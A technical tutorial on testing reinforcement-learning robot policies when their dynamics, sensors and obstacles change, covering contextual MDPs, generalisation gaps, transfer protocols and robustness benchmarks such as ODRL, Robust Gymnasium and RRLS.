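# Testing reinforcement-learning agents across robot dynamics, observability and moving obstacles

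## What it means to test a policy by changing its robot, its sensors and its surroundings

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards actions that scored higher. For robots, most of this training happens in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps the robot's current sensor readings, or its readings so far, to an action.

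Researchers compare policies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Many benchmarks use one unchanging simulation to train and test a policy. Others vary the simulation by making the floor slippery, swapping the robot's body, shortening the range of its sensors or making the obstacles move. They record how often the robot still finishes its task and how often it breaks a safety rule. Each thing that varies is a factor, and one full setting of robot, sensors and surroundings is a condition.

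### The running example: a car and some coloured zones

A small wheeled robot on a walled floor with coloured zones must drive into the blue zone without entering the green or yellow one. This task is simplified from one in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark by Guo, Işık and colleagues that varies several factors. The robot, called Car, steers by unequally driving two separately powered wheels, and a third wheel rolls freely behind them.

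The state is the complete description of the simulated world at one instant, including the car's position, how fast it is moving and turning, and the position of every zone. The observation is the information the policy receives, which is usually less than the full state. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, describes a car of this design whose onboard sensors deliver 24 numbers, including its acceleration, its velocity and the motion of its rear wheel. None of these numbers gives the position of a zone, so the car also has LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser light to measure the distance to surrounding objects.

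Simulated LiDAR can be much tidier than real LiDAR. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Objects* describes a separate LiDAR for each class of object that detects only that class. The policy gets these readings instead of a map. In one mode, each reading equals e^(−αD), where D is the distance to the object and α sets how quickly the signal fades, so the reading is close to 1 when the object is near and falls towards 0 as it recedes.

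At each time step the policy outputs an action, here two numbers between −1 and 1 that set the force on the left and right wheels. The simulator moves the world forward one step and returns a reward. Guo and colleagues used +1 for reaching the required zone and −1 for entering a forbidden one. Other designers give rewards more often. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot receives (D_last − D_now)β at every step, a small reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the goal, and a further reward on arrival. Total reward therefore measures different things in different benchmarks, even when the tasks look the same.

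An episode is one attempt at the task. In the example, it ends when the car enters the blue zone, enters a forbidden zone, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The simulator moves the zones to new positions at the start of each episode, so a memorised route would not work reliably.

A training run consists of many episodes, with updates to the policy in between. A common algorithm for the updates is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience and improving the policy on it, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes in any one update. Guo and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps, or at least 15,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Training involves random choices throughout, including the policy's initial settings and the layouts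 it encounters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different policies.

### The model behind the task

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of possible actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
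- R, the reward function;
- p(s₀), the distribution from which the simulator draws the starting state.

"Markov" means that, under T, the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The state must therefore include the car's velocity as well as its position. Otherwise, a parked car and a car rolling fast towards the green zone could share a state, even though their next positions differ.

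The goal of training is to find a policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Guo and colleagues set γ to 0.998 for the zone tasks. A reward 500 steps away then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a quick route to the blue zone is worth more than a slow one. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret the discounted sum as the total reward expected if every step had a probability 1 − γ of ending the run.

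A policy in an MDP receives the state itself. Robots can rarely observe the state directly, so the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations O and an observation function φ that maps the state to sensor readings. This function may be random, as with a noisy sensor. Partial observability matters when the current observation omits information that the best action depends on.

Memory can recover some of the missing information. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot can move east or west, but one move in ten goes the wrong way, and the robot stays put if the end of the row blocks its move. It starts with a probability of one third of being on each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not find the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.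 After it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's view has not changed, but it can now be fairly confident that it is at the east end. The car also needs memory to deal with a moving zone, because one LiDAR scan gives the distance to the zone but it takes at least two to tell whether the zone is approaching.

### Context: what stays fixed while the car drives

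An MDP or a POMDP describes one world, so testing a policy in many worlds requires a model that can vary. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) define a function that takes a context c and returns an MDP, M(c), with its own transition rule, reward and starting distribution. The environment picks c at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. They had websites in mind rather than robots, since visitors of different ages respond differently to the same page and a visitor's age does not change during a visit.

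For the car, c might consist of a floor friction of 0.4, a payload of 2 kg and a LiDAR range of 3 m. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) gives similar examples, including joint friction, payload and the wind acting on a helicopter. In that paper, a context can drift slowly, as friction does in a badly maintained joint, but it normally stays constant within an episode.

Hallak and colleagues object to the alternative of writing friction into the state and keeping an ordinary MDP, because the state space then splits into unconnected parts. Nothing the car does on a dry floor can bring it to a state in which the floor is wet, so the model has two separate sets of states and doesn't show that driving on the dry floor and driving on the wet floor are versions of one task.

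Published definitions differ on whether the context can change the observation function. Hallak and colleagues and Benjamins and colleagues define the context as changing the transition rule, the reward and the starting distribution. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let it change the observation function as well. A benchmark that shortens the LiDAR's range needs this wider definition, under which each factor corresponds to a specific part of the model.

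| What the designer changes | Where it enters | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, mass, motor strength | Transition rule | The same braking force stops the car later on ice |
| Body | Transition rule, sometimes also the actions and observations | Larger wheels, or legs in place of wheels |
| Type, range or noise of a sensor | Observation function | LiDAR detects zones at 1 m instead of 3 m |
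| Starting layout | Starting distribution | The blue zone begins further away |
| Presence and position of obstacles | State | Where the green zone is at this step |
| Speed setting of obstacles | Transition rule, through the context | The green zone drifts slowly or quickly |

The last two rows are easy to mix up. Once the green zone moves, its position changes at every step, so it is part of the state and the policy has to react to it during the episode. The speed setting is context, because the designer chose it before the episode began and the simulator uses it at each step to compute the zone's next position. If the zone speeds up and slows down at random, its current speed is also part of the state, and the context is whatever governs the randomness, such as the top speed. The position of a zone that never moves could count as either state or context, since it also stays constant for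 the whole episode. It is usually simpler to leave it in the starting state and keep the context for what the designer means to vary.

Some changes don't fit the definition neatly because they happen mid-episode. For example, friction changes when a car drives from dry concrete onto a wet patch. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes models that draw the context once per episode from models in which it evolves step by step, either on its own or in response to the state and the robot's actions. A designer who wants to include the wet patch can use a model whose context evolves, or can make the patch part of the floor plan and so part of the state.

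The tester must also decide whether the policy receives c as an input. If it does not, the problem is partially observable even when the sensors report everything else perfectly, because friction affects the best action but appears in no single reading. A policy with memory can still infer friction from how far the car slid after the last few wheel commands. Kirk and colleagues point out that a designer can usually read the context from the simulator, but the robot will not have it after deployment. A score from a policy that was given the true friction value may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of a robot that has to infer it.

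The abbreviation CMDP has two meanings in this literature. Kirk and colleagues use it for the contextual MDP, whereas Ji and colleagues use it for the constrained MDP, in which the policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected safety costs below set limits.

### When a new body brings new controls

All three contextual definitions keep the set of actions the same in every context. Giving the car heavier wheels or a longer chassis fits these definitions, because the policy still outputs two wheel forces and only their effect changes. Replacing the car with a four-legged robot falls outside them because it changes the set of actions. A policy trained on the car cannot run on Safety-Gymnasium's Ant, which takes eight joint torques instead of two wheel forces and has onboard sensors that output 40 numbers instead of 24.

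Two robots can have the same number of inputs and outputs but use them differently. Point and Racecar, two other robots in the collection, each have 12 onboard sensor values and two actions, so a policy trained for one would accept the other's inputs. But Point's second action sets how fast the body rotates, while Racecar's sets the angle of the front wheel, and the permitted ranges also differ. A poor result after such a swap would mostly reflect this mismatch. To compare bodies fairly, a designer has to build a shared interface that gives each input and output the same meaning on every robot, or train a new policy for each body. The second option measures how hard each body is to control, but not whether any one policy can handle the change.

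### Why one fixed environment is not enough

Let J(π, c) denote the average score of policy π in context c. A benchmark with one fixed environment measures J only in the training context. Robustness concerns the value of J in other contexts.

Suppose one policy for the car cuts the wheel force at a set distance from the edge of the green zone, a distance that happens to suit a dry floor. Another compares its wheel commands with the measured deceleration and brakes earlier when the car slides. On the dry floor, both stop in time and get the same score. Ten thousand more episodes there would measure that score more precisely but would not distinguish the policies, while a test on a wet floor could. A lower score on the wet floor may partly mean that the task has become harder, because a slippery surface lengthens any controller's stopping distance.

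Kirk and colleagues liken the habit of testing policies in their training environment to evaluating a statistical model on the data used to fit it. They say this habit has produced policies that do badly when the environment changes slightly, and that often fail when only the random seed for the starting situation is new.

This is a safety problem for a robot that shares a building with people. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei say that robots which interact with people should never injure them while learning, and note that training takes place mostly or entirely in simulation, where mistakes are harmless. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. Suppose they trained the car unloaded, on a dry floor, among stationary obstacles, and the warehouse that buys it has wet patches, heavy boxes and staff walking about.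 The policy will still issue wheel commands, because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, and an ordinary policy has no way to detect that an input is unlike anything in training.

Letting the robot keep learning after deployment does not remove the difficulty. Kirk and colleagues observe that current methods are often too unsafe, or need too much experience, to learn from scratch in the real world, and that even a policy that keeps learning must behave acceptably when first deployed. They also argue that in high-stakes uses someone will probably have to verify or audit the policy, at considerable expense, and repeat the process after every update. A single policy that already works across the expected conditions needs that inspection only once.

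## Decide what to claim and separate training conditions from test conditions

Suppose a team tests its method on a car at several levels of floor friction and reports that the method handles slippery floors. This could mean that the method can train a good policy on a slippery floor, that a policy trained on a dry floor still works on a slippery one, or that the dry-floor policy recovers after some driving on the slippery floor. The same method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the designer has to choose which claim to test before planning any runs.

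### Three claims that a sweep can support

A retraining sweep trains a new policy in each condition and tests it in that same condition. A zero-shot transfer test runs a trained policy in a new condition without further training. An adaptation test gives the policy some experience in the new condition and measures how much it improves. The success rates below are invented, and all are for one method on the car task.

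| Floor friction | New policy trained on this floor | Policy trained only at 0.8 | The 0.8 policy after 200 more training episodes on this floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 96% | – |
| 0.4 | 94% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 12% | 35% |

The retraining sweep makes the method look excellent, and a paper could truthfully report that success stayed above 90% at every friction level. But a warehouse that buys one policy trained on a dry floor and then spills water would get the 12% success rate. The number of trained policies is therefore the first thing to check in a published sweep. A retraining sweep is still the right experiment for an operator who plans to train a separate policy for every site.

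Zero-shot transfer can include some adaptation. Kirk and colleagues score a policy on a single episode and let it adapt within that episode, so a car that slides once, remembers it and brakes earlier the next time in that episode still counts as zero-shot. If a policy adapts over several episodes, the number it gets before scoring must be agreed. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the series of episodes in one condition a trial and write K for the number of unscored episodes at the start. With K = 0, the car's first skid lowers its score, whereas with K = 2 it has two episodes to learn how far it slides before scoring starts. Beck and colleagues note that unscored episodes allow riskier exploration, which is a good reason for a safety benchmark to count violations in those episodes too.

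The term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" can mislead because it usually refers to methods that first fit a large set of reward-labelled data for the new objective. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not suit zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where the policy must do well on its first attempt with no earlier data.

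If the policy continues training in the new condition, the benefit of its earlier training can be measured in several ways. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists the jumpstart (how much better the policy initially performs than one starting from scratch), the time saved in reaching a chosen score, the difference in final performance, and the ratio of total rewards collected by a fixed stopping point. It also separates weak transfer, which ignores the time spent on earlier training, from strong transfer, which includes it in the learning curve. If a policy needed 15 million steps on a dry floor and another 100,000 on a wet one, weak transfer counts only the 100,000, while strong transfer counts all 15.1 million, which may be more than training from scratch on the wet floor would take.

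Randomising a hidden factor does not guarantee that a test requires the policy to infer it. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) put a randomly moving agent in a small grid world with a hidden wind. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve the best possible prediction of the next step. The improvement was 0.871 on their information scale when averaged equally over the interior positions, headings and actions, but only 0.077 for the situations the agent reached. Most of the difference arose because the wind had already blown the agent to one side, so its position revealed the wind. When they moved the agent to a random position and heading every ten steps, the improvement rose to 0.411. They trained no policies, but their result suggests that a good score under random friction does not prove that a policy has inferred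 the friction, because a policy without memory could do just as well if the current observation already reveals it.

### Choosing the training and test contexts

To test zero-shot transfer and adaptation, the simulator must draw contexts from one set, C_train, during training and from another, C_test, during testing. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) requires that the sets share no context, although their ranges may overlap. If the car trained at frictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a test at 0.5 is interpolation and a test at 0.2 is extrapolation.

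With two factors, a test can also combine values from training in a new way. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In their example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines two values that never occurred together in training. For the car, this could mean testing it loaded on a wet floor after training it loaded on dry floors and unloaded on wet ones.

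Their formal definition is narrower than their example. It requires the test context to lie in the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), so (0.5, 0.5) lies outside it. Authors may follow either version, so the actual values are more useful to a reader than the label.

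Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by difficulty. Their ranking depends on whether a factor's values have a natural order, as friction values do, or form an unordered set, such as a choice of robot bodies. From easiest to hardest, they expect:

1. interpolation on an ordered factor, such as a friction between two familiar ones;
2. a familiar value of an unordered factor in a new combination, such as a known body on a floor it has not driven on;
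3. extrapolation on an ordered factor, such as a friction below the training range;
4. extrapolation on an unordered factor, such as an entirely new body.

A test gets harder with each additional factor that falls outside its training range. Training on more contexts or a wider range makes the test easier, but more episodes in the same contexts help only up to a point. The ranking is based on argument and can't settle every comparison. For example, a friction value slightly outside the training range may well be easier to handle than a new combination of body and floor. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect a standard method to succeed on tests that involve extrapolation without prior knowledge or some way of adapting.

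Whether a test condition is familiar also depends on what the agent observes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models to predict the effects of actions in one room of a four-room grid, then tested them in the other rooms, where the same movement rules applied. Models that received global coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates lay far outside the training range. Models that received distances to nearby obstacles lost much less accuracy. Mesbah and Wu measured prediction error, not task success, and they describe the distance input as an optimistic reference because it suits this kind of shift. The distinction still applies to the car. If the simulator moves the whole layout ten metres east, the LiDAR readings stay the same, but a policy that relied on map coordinates would receive values that were absent from its training.

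*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the full protocol. It has 20 contexts for training, 20 for tests inside the training range and 20 for tests outside it, with 10 episodes per context and 10 seeds. Keeping the two test sets separate matters because a single average over all 40 could hide a sharp drop in performance outside the range.

### The generalisation gap

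The usual summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, which compares the score J(π, c) across the two sets of contexts:

Gap(π) = average of J(π, c) over C_train − average of J(π, c) over C_test.

In the invented table, the dry-floor policy scores 96% in training and 12% at a friction of 0.2, a gap of 84 points.

A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. If a policy picks its wheel commands at random and reaches the blue zone in 2% of episodes on either floor, its gap is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as that of a policy that always succeeds on both. A method can also shrink its gap by doing worse in training while its test score stays the same. A large gap may partly reflect a harder test condition, and comparing the policy with a specialist, a policy trained directly in that condition, can help reveal this.

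Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the test score first. They would use the gap to break ties, or when a user values a predictable score after deployment over the highest expected score.

An experiment by Grigsby and colleagues shows why the results should include both averages. They trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements, once under fixed physics and once under varied wind and gravity. The policy trained under varied physics had a larger error in joint position in distribution (132.7 against 117.2), but a smaller one under wind and gravity outside the training range (151.6 against 194.7). They attribute the larger error in distribution to the policy being unable to identify the current physics and so averaging its actions over all the physics it was trained on. When they added a component that infers the physics from recent experience, the errors fell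 to 121.5 in distribution and 145.9 outside the training range.

### The protocol of Packer and colleagues

Much of this practice goes back to *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018). They complained that every group tested generalisation on different tasks with different rules, so they built a common test from six simulated environments. Four were classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm and holding a pendulum upright. The other two were walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

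Each environment had three versions. In the deterministic version, D, the physics stayed at its default values. In the random version, R, the simulator drew each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. In the extreme version, E, it drew each parameter from two intervals on either side of the R interval. For Hopper, joint friction was 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 in E. Motor power and torso density varied in the same way. Because all the parameters in E lie outside their R intervals at the same time, a failure there cannot be attributed to friction alone.

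Training on each version and testing on each version gives nine pairs. Packer and colleagues write them as two letters, with training first, and reduce them to three scores:

- Default is the success rate on DD.
- Interpolation is the success rate on RR.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of DR, DE and RE, that is, (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

A very low success rate on any one pair lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. Success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 32%. If any rate is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

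The researchers counted successes instead of reward because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and with it the reward, even when the robot walks equally far. For both walking robots, success meant covering 20 metres. They chose each algorithm's settings by its success in the version of the environment it trained on, so the shifted test conditions did not influence the tuning.

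The study compared two plain algorithms, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), with two designed for generalisation, EPOpt and RL². A2C learns to estimate future reward alongside the policy and uses the estimate to judge actions. EPOpt trains first on all episodes and then on only the worst-scoring tenth, so that the policy prepares for hard conditions. RL² uses a network that keeps its memory across the episodes of a trial, here two, so that the policy can adapt to the current physics. EPOpt and RL² each ran on top of both A2C and PPO. The table gives success rates averaged over the six environments and five runs. Only the RL² rows use networks with memory.

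| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. Training on varied physics was enough for fairly good interpolation. The exception among the specialised algorithms was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on all three scores and had the best interpolation, though plain A2C extrapolated better. EPOpt with PPO did better than plain PPO on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have continuous actions, but worse on the other three environments.

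A small gap between scores can result from poor performance in both conditions, as it did for RL² with PPO. Its score fell by less than one point from Default to Extrapolation, while A2C's fell by more than 14, but A2C still succeeded about three times as often in the extrapolation tests. RL² mostly failed to learn the default tasks, so its low scores elsewhere provide little evidence about whether adaptation helps.

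The averages also hide large differences between tasks. PPO's success on Hopper fell from 85.5% to 39.7% to 10.4% across the three scores, whereas A2C on the pole-balancing task still succeeded 93.6% of the time in extrapolation. The size of the drop partly reflects the benchmark's design, since the team set the ranges by hand so that a policy trained in D would struggle in R and fail in E.

Later work has weakened the case against memory. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) gave the policy and the reward estimator separate memories and used a newer algorithm that learns from stored experience. On Hopper, their policy matched EPOpt with PPO in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation, without access to the physics parameters. Cutting the history used in training from 64 steps to 5 raised Hopper's extrapolation success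 from 29% to 42%. The poor results for memory in 2018 were therefore at least partly due to implementation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found in *RobustRLlib* that robust methods now beat standard ones on average, although the lead shrinks from 10.3 to 5.1 points as the shifts grow.

### ClearNav: equal in training, unequal in clutter

Two policies with the same training score can perform differently when test conditions differ from training conditions, as a recent drone experiment shows. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) trained policies to fly a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) to a goal using a forward-facing depth camera. They used a simulator with differentiable equations, so the training program could calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the score for a whole flight and adjust the policy accordingly. This method is called differentiable physics. Ordinary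 reinforcement learning has to estimate the effect of such a change from sampled outcomes. The same testing rules apply to policies trained either way.

Training began in an empty walled arena and continued in cluttered scenes. The baseline policy used an existing cost function. A second policy added only a penalty for flying fast near obstacles. The full ClearNav policy also had a penalty for flying sideways and a term that turned the camera towards the path ahead.

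The baseline and the policy with the single added penalty both reached about 99% success on new scenes of the first-stage type, so this test showed no benefit from the penalty. Azad and colleagues then ran the baseline and full ClearNav through 18 new scenarios with 5 to 80 obstacles, different arena sizes and different commanded speeds, for 2,304 flights per policy. The baseline succeeded in 90.3% of flights and collided in 8.2%, while ClearNav succeeded in 97.1% and collided in 2.9%. ClearNav had the higher success rate in 17 scenarios and tied in the easiest, where both policies always succeeded.

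The 99% and 97.1% figures come from different policies, so the difference between them is not ClearNav's generalisation gap. The two policies in the 18-scenario test also differed in their training speeds as well as their cost functions. In the first stage, the baseline trained at commanded speeds of 1 to 5 m/s and ClearNav at 0.5 to 10 m/s. A scenario that commands 7 to 10 m/s therefore tests speed extrapolation for the baseline but interpolation for ClearNav.

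Azad and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to a fair comparison. They commanded the baseline and the policy with the single added penalty, which had tied at 99%, to fly at 2 to 4 m/s in four of the scenarios. The baseline had a success rate of 90.6%, compared with 97.2% for the other policy, which also flew faster on average. The most likely reason for the earlier tie is that a penalty for speed near obstacles has very little effect in an empty arena.

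Full ClearNav's advantage over the baseline is less certain with moving obstacles, which neither policy had encountered in training. Across 11 such scenarios, full ClearNav succeeded in 73.9% of flights and the baseline in 64.0%, but with only 24 flights per policy in each scenario, the difference was not statistically significant.

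## Change the physics of one robot

Physics is the easiest thing to change in a simulated robot, because the robot's inputs, outputs, goal and reward can all stay the same. The designer only edits numbers in the physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion. Most of the benchmarks in this section use the MuJoCo engine, which stores values such as the mass of each body part, the range of each joint and the friction of each surface. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six simulated robots, has one command to read these values and another to overwrite them.

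A short formula shows what some of these edits do. When the car locks its wheels and skids, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the car's speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the strength of gravity. At 1 m/s on a dry floor with μ = 0.8, the car stops in 6.4 cm. With a tenth of the friction it needs 64 cm. A tenth of the gravity has the same effect, because the car then presses on the floor with a tenth of the force. Mass does not appear in the formula, since a loaded car needs more force to stop but also grips the floor harder. A load does make the car slower to speed up if its motors are weak. A sweep over payload alone could therefore suggest that a policy copes with changed physics without ever altering how far the car skids.

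Edits to limb length or joint range change which movements the robot can make. In *ODRL*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) cut the joint ranges of a simulated hand's index finger and thumb to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their original size, which makes it much harder to grasp an object. The same policy still fits the hand, but it would not if the edit had added or removed a joint.

The benchmark has to insert delay between the policy and the robot, because delay is not a property of the robot's body. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues hold each command in a queue for a set number of control steps before the robot executes it. To delay sensor readings, they interpolate between stored ones, so the delay can be shorter than one step. With an 80-millisecond delay, a car moving at 1 m/s travels 8 cm before its brakes respond, which is more than its braking distance on a dry floor.

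### A worked specification: friction and gravity in ODRL

ODRL covers "off-dynamics" reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns mostly under one set of physics and must perform under another. Lyu and colleagues call the unedited robot the source domain and the edited one the target domain. For each of four walking robots they define 20 targets: four levels of friction, four of gravity, six restrictions of joint range and six changes of limb or torso size. The friction and gravity levels are 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the original value. The table applies these levels to the example car, changing friction or gravity but not both.

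| Multiplier | Friction | Gravity (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 64 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 13 cm |
| 1 (source) | 0.8 | 9.8 | 6.4 cm |
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 3.2 cm |
| 5 | 4.0 | 49 | 1.3 cm |

The lowest level in this sweep adds 57 cm to the stopping distance and the highest removes only 5 cm, so a car policy would probably fail at the lowest level and perform almost normally at the highest. At five times normal gravity, a walking robot has to hold up five times its normal weight with the same motors, so a low score may mean that no policy could walk well. Training a specialist at that level would show how much of the drop in score comes from the harder task.

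The specification must also state how much target data a method may use. In the main ODRL comparison, each method gets a million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target. When the target data are a fixed recording, the walking and hand tasks provide only 5,000 transitions, each a single step with its action and outcome. Scores are based only on performance in the target, averaged over five seeds. Because methods learn from target data, ODRL tests adaptation, and a good result does not show that a policy would have worked in the new physics without those data. To turn the friction levels into a zero-shot test, a designer can train at a multiplier of 1, freeze the policy and run it at all five levels, with the unchanged level as a control.

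Lyu and colleagues ran the main comparison on 16 of the 80 walking tasks. These tasks covered two robots and, for friction and gravity, only the 0.5 and 5 levels. No method was best on every type of task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, did well on many of the shifts when it trained on a mix of source and target data. When gravity or limb size had changed, training SAC first in the source and then in the target often gave worse results.

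The size of an edit was also a poor guide to its difficulty. Nearly all the methods Lyu and colleagues tried with recorded target data did well on the four-legged Ant under the hardest restriction of its ankle joints. Scores in the source did not reliably predict scores in the target either. With Ant's friction halved, VGDF, a method that filters out source data estimated to be unhelpful, did well in the target and badly in the source. This is understandable because VGDF selects its data to suit the target, but it means a tester cannot pick the best method by its source score.

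### Fixed, random, adversarial and time-varying changes

Each ODRL target has fixed physics. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more ways to apply a change, across more than 60 tasks. The tester can disturb the policy's observations and rewards, its actions or the environment, and choose how often to do so.

A random change draws a new value from a distribution, for example once per episode. A time-varying change follows a schedule. For Ant, Gu and colleagues set

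gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 · sin(0.5i),

where i is a counter that rises during training. Gravity then swings between 9.81, its normal value on Earth, and 19.62, while the wind varies on the same cycle. The one-legged Hopper has a torso and foot that lengthen and shrink in a similar way. When physics drifts like this, an estimate that a policy with memory made earlier goes out of date.

On the Ant task, OMPO, an algorithm meant to handle changing dynamics, scored much lower under this schedule than with no disturbance. Average gravity under the schedule is 50% above normal, so the comparison mixes the effect of extra weight with the effect of varying gravity. Robust Gymnasium also has a setting that holds gravity at 14.715 m/s², and a run with that setting would show how much each effect contributed to the loss.

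In an adversarial change, a second program, the adversary, searches for the disturbance that hurts the policy most within set limits. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary trains alongside the policy and pushes on parts of the robot at every step. Gu and colleagues used a large language model as an adversary to alter Ant's observations, which lowered a PPO policy's reward more than uniform random noise did. A good score is less informative when the adversary is weak, because it may miss a disturbance that would have made the robot fall.

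Gu and colleagues apply a disturbance either during both training and testing (a retraining sweep) or during testing alone (zero-shot transfer). When they added noise to the observations and actions of the two-legged HalfCheetah, PPO's reward fell faster if the noise appeared only during testing.

### Good on average or good at worst

A designer who tests several physics settings must decide how to combine the scores. With J(π, c) again for the score and C for the set of contexts, the average-case aim is

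max over π of the average of J(π, c) over c in C,

and the worst-case aim is

max over π of [ min over c in C of J(π, c) ].

This second expression is the max-min objective. It takes each policy's score in the context where that policy does worst, and selects the policy for which this score is highest.

The average-case and worst-case aims can favour different policies. Suppose floor friction is equally likely to take any value from 0.1 to 1.0, and the car approaches the green zone at 1 m/s. One policy brakes 26 cm before the zone, which is early enough on any floor with friction of at least 0.2, or about 89% of floors. Another brakes 51 cm before the zone and never slides in, but it drives so cautiously that it runs out of time in a fifth of episodes on every floor. The first policy is better on average, succeeding 89% of the time compared with 80%, but the second is better in the worst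 case because it still succeeds 80% of the time on floors with friction below 0.2, where the first always fails.

Domain randomisation, the usual way to train for the average, draws new physics from a chosen range at the start of each training episode. A common way to train for the worst case is to let an adversary choose the physics. Zouitine and colleagues compared the two on five of their robots, varying three values at once, such as floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass for Hopper. The suite's default test grid divides each of the three ranges into ten, which gives 1,000 versions of each robot.

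Every method trained for five million steps with ten random seeds. TD3, a standard algorithm, trained only on the unedited robot. M2TD3 adds an adversary that searches for the physics in which the policy performs worst. In NR-MDP, an adversary instead mixes its own actions into the robot's. The scores below are averages over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

| Method | Worst point on the grid | Average over the grid |
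|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation had the best average score and M2TD3 had the best worst-case score, as their aims would suggest. RARL scored higher than TD3 in the worst case but lower on average.

The worst-case ranking is less certain than the average-case ranking. M2TD3 scored 1 with a spread of 1.01, and domain randomisation scored 0.52 with a spread of 1.16. Zouitine and colleagues say that high variance prevents statistical conclusions in many environments. Results also differed widely between robots. In the worst case, domain randomisation scored 1.07 on HalfCheetah, slightly beating M2TD3, but only 0.06 on Ant.

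The grid also favours the methods that vary the physics. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 train on the same ranges that the test uses, so for them the test is interpolation. TD3 trains only on the reference values. Hopper's reference torso mass is 3.53, but the grid runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so the test never includes the torso mass TD3 trained on.

A finite grid can miss the true worst case, which may lie between two tested settings. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, make this objection to training on a limited set of candidate models, and it applies equally to testing. Noise, by contrast, can make the worst case look worse than it is. If each grid point gets only a few episodes, the lowest of 1,000 averages will partly reflect bad luck.

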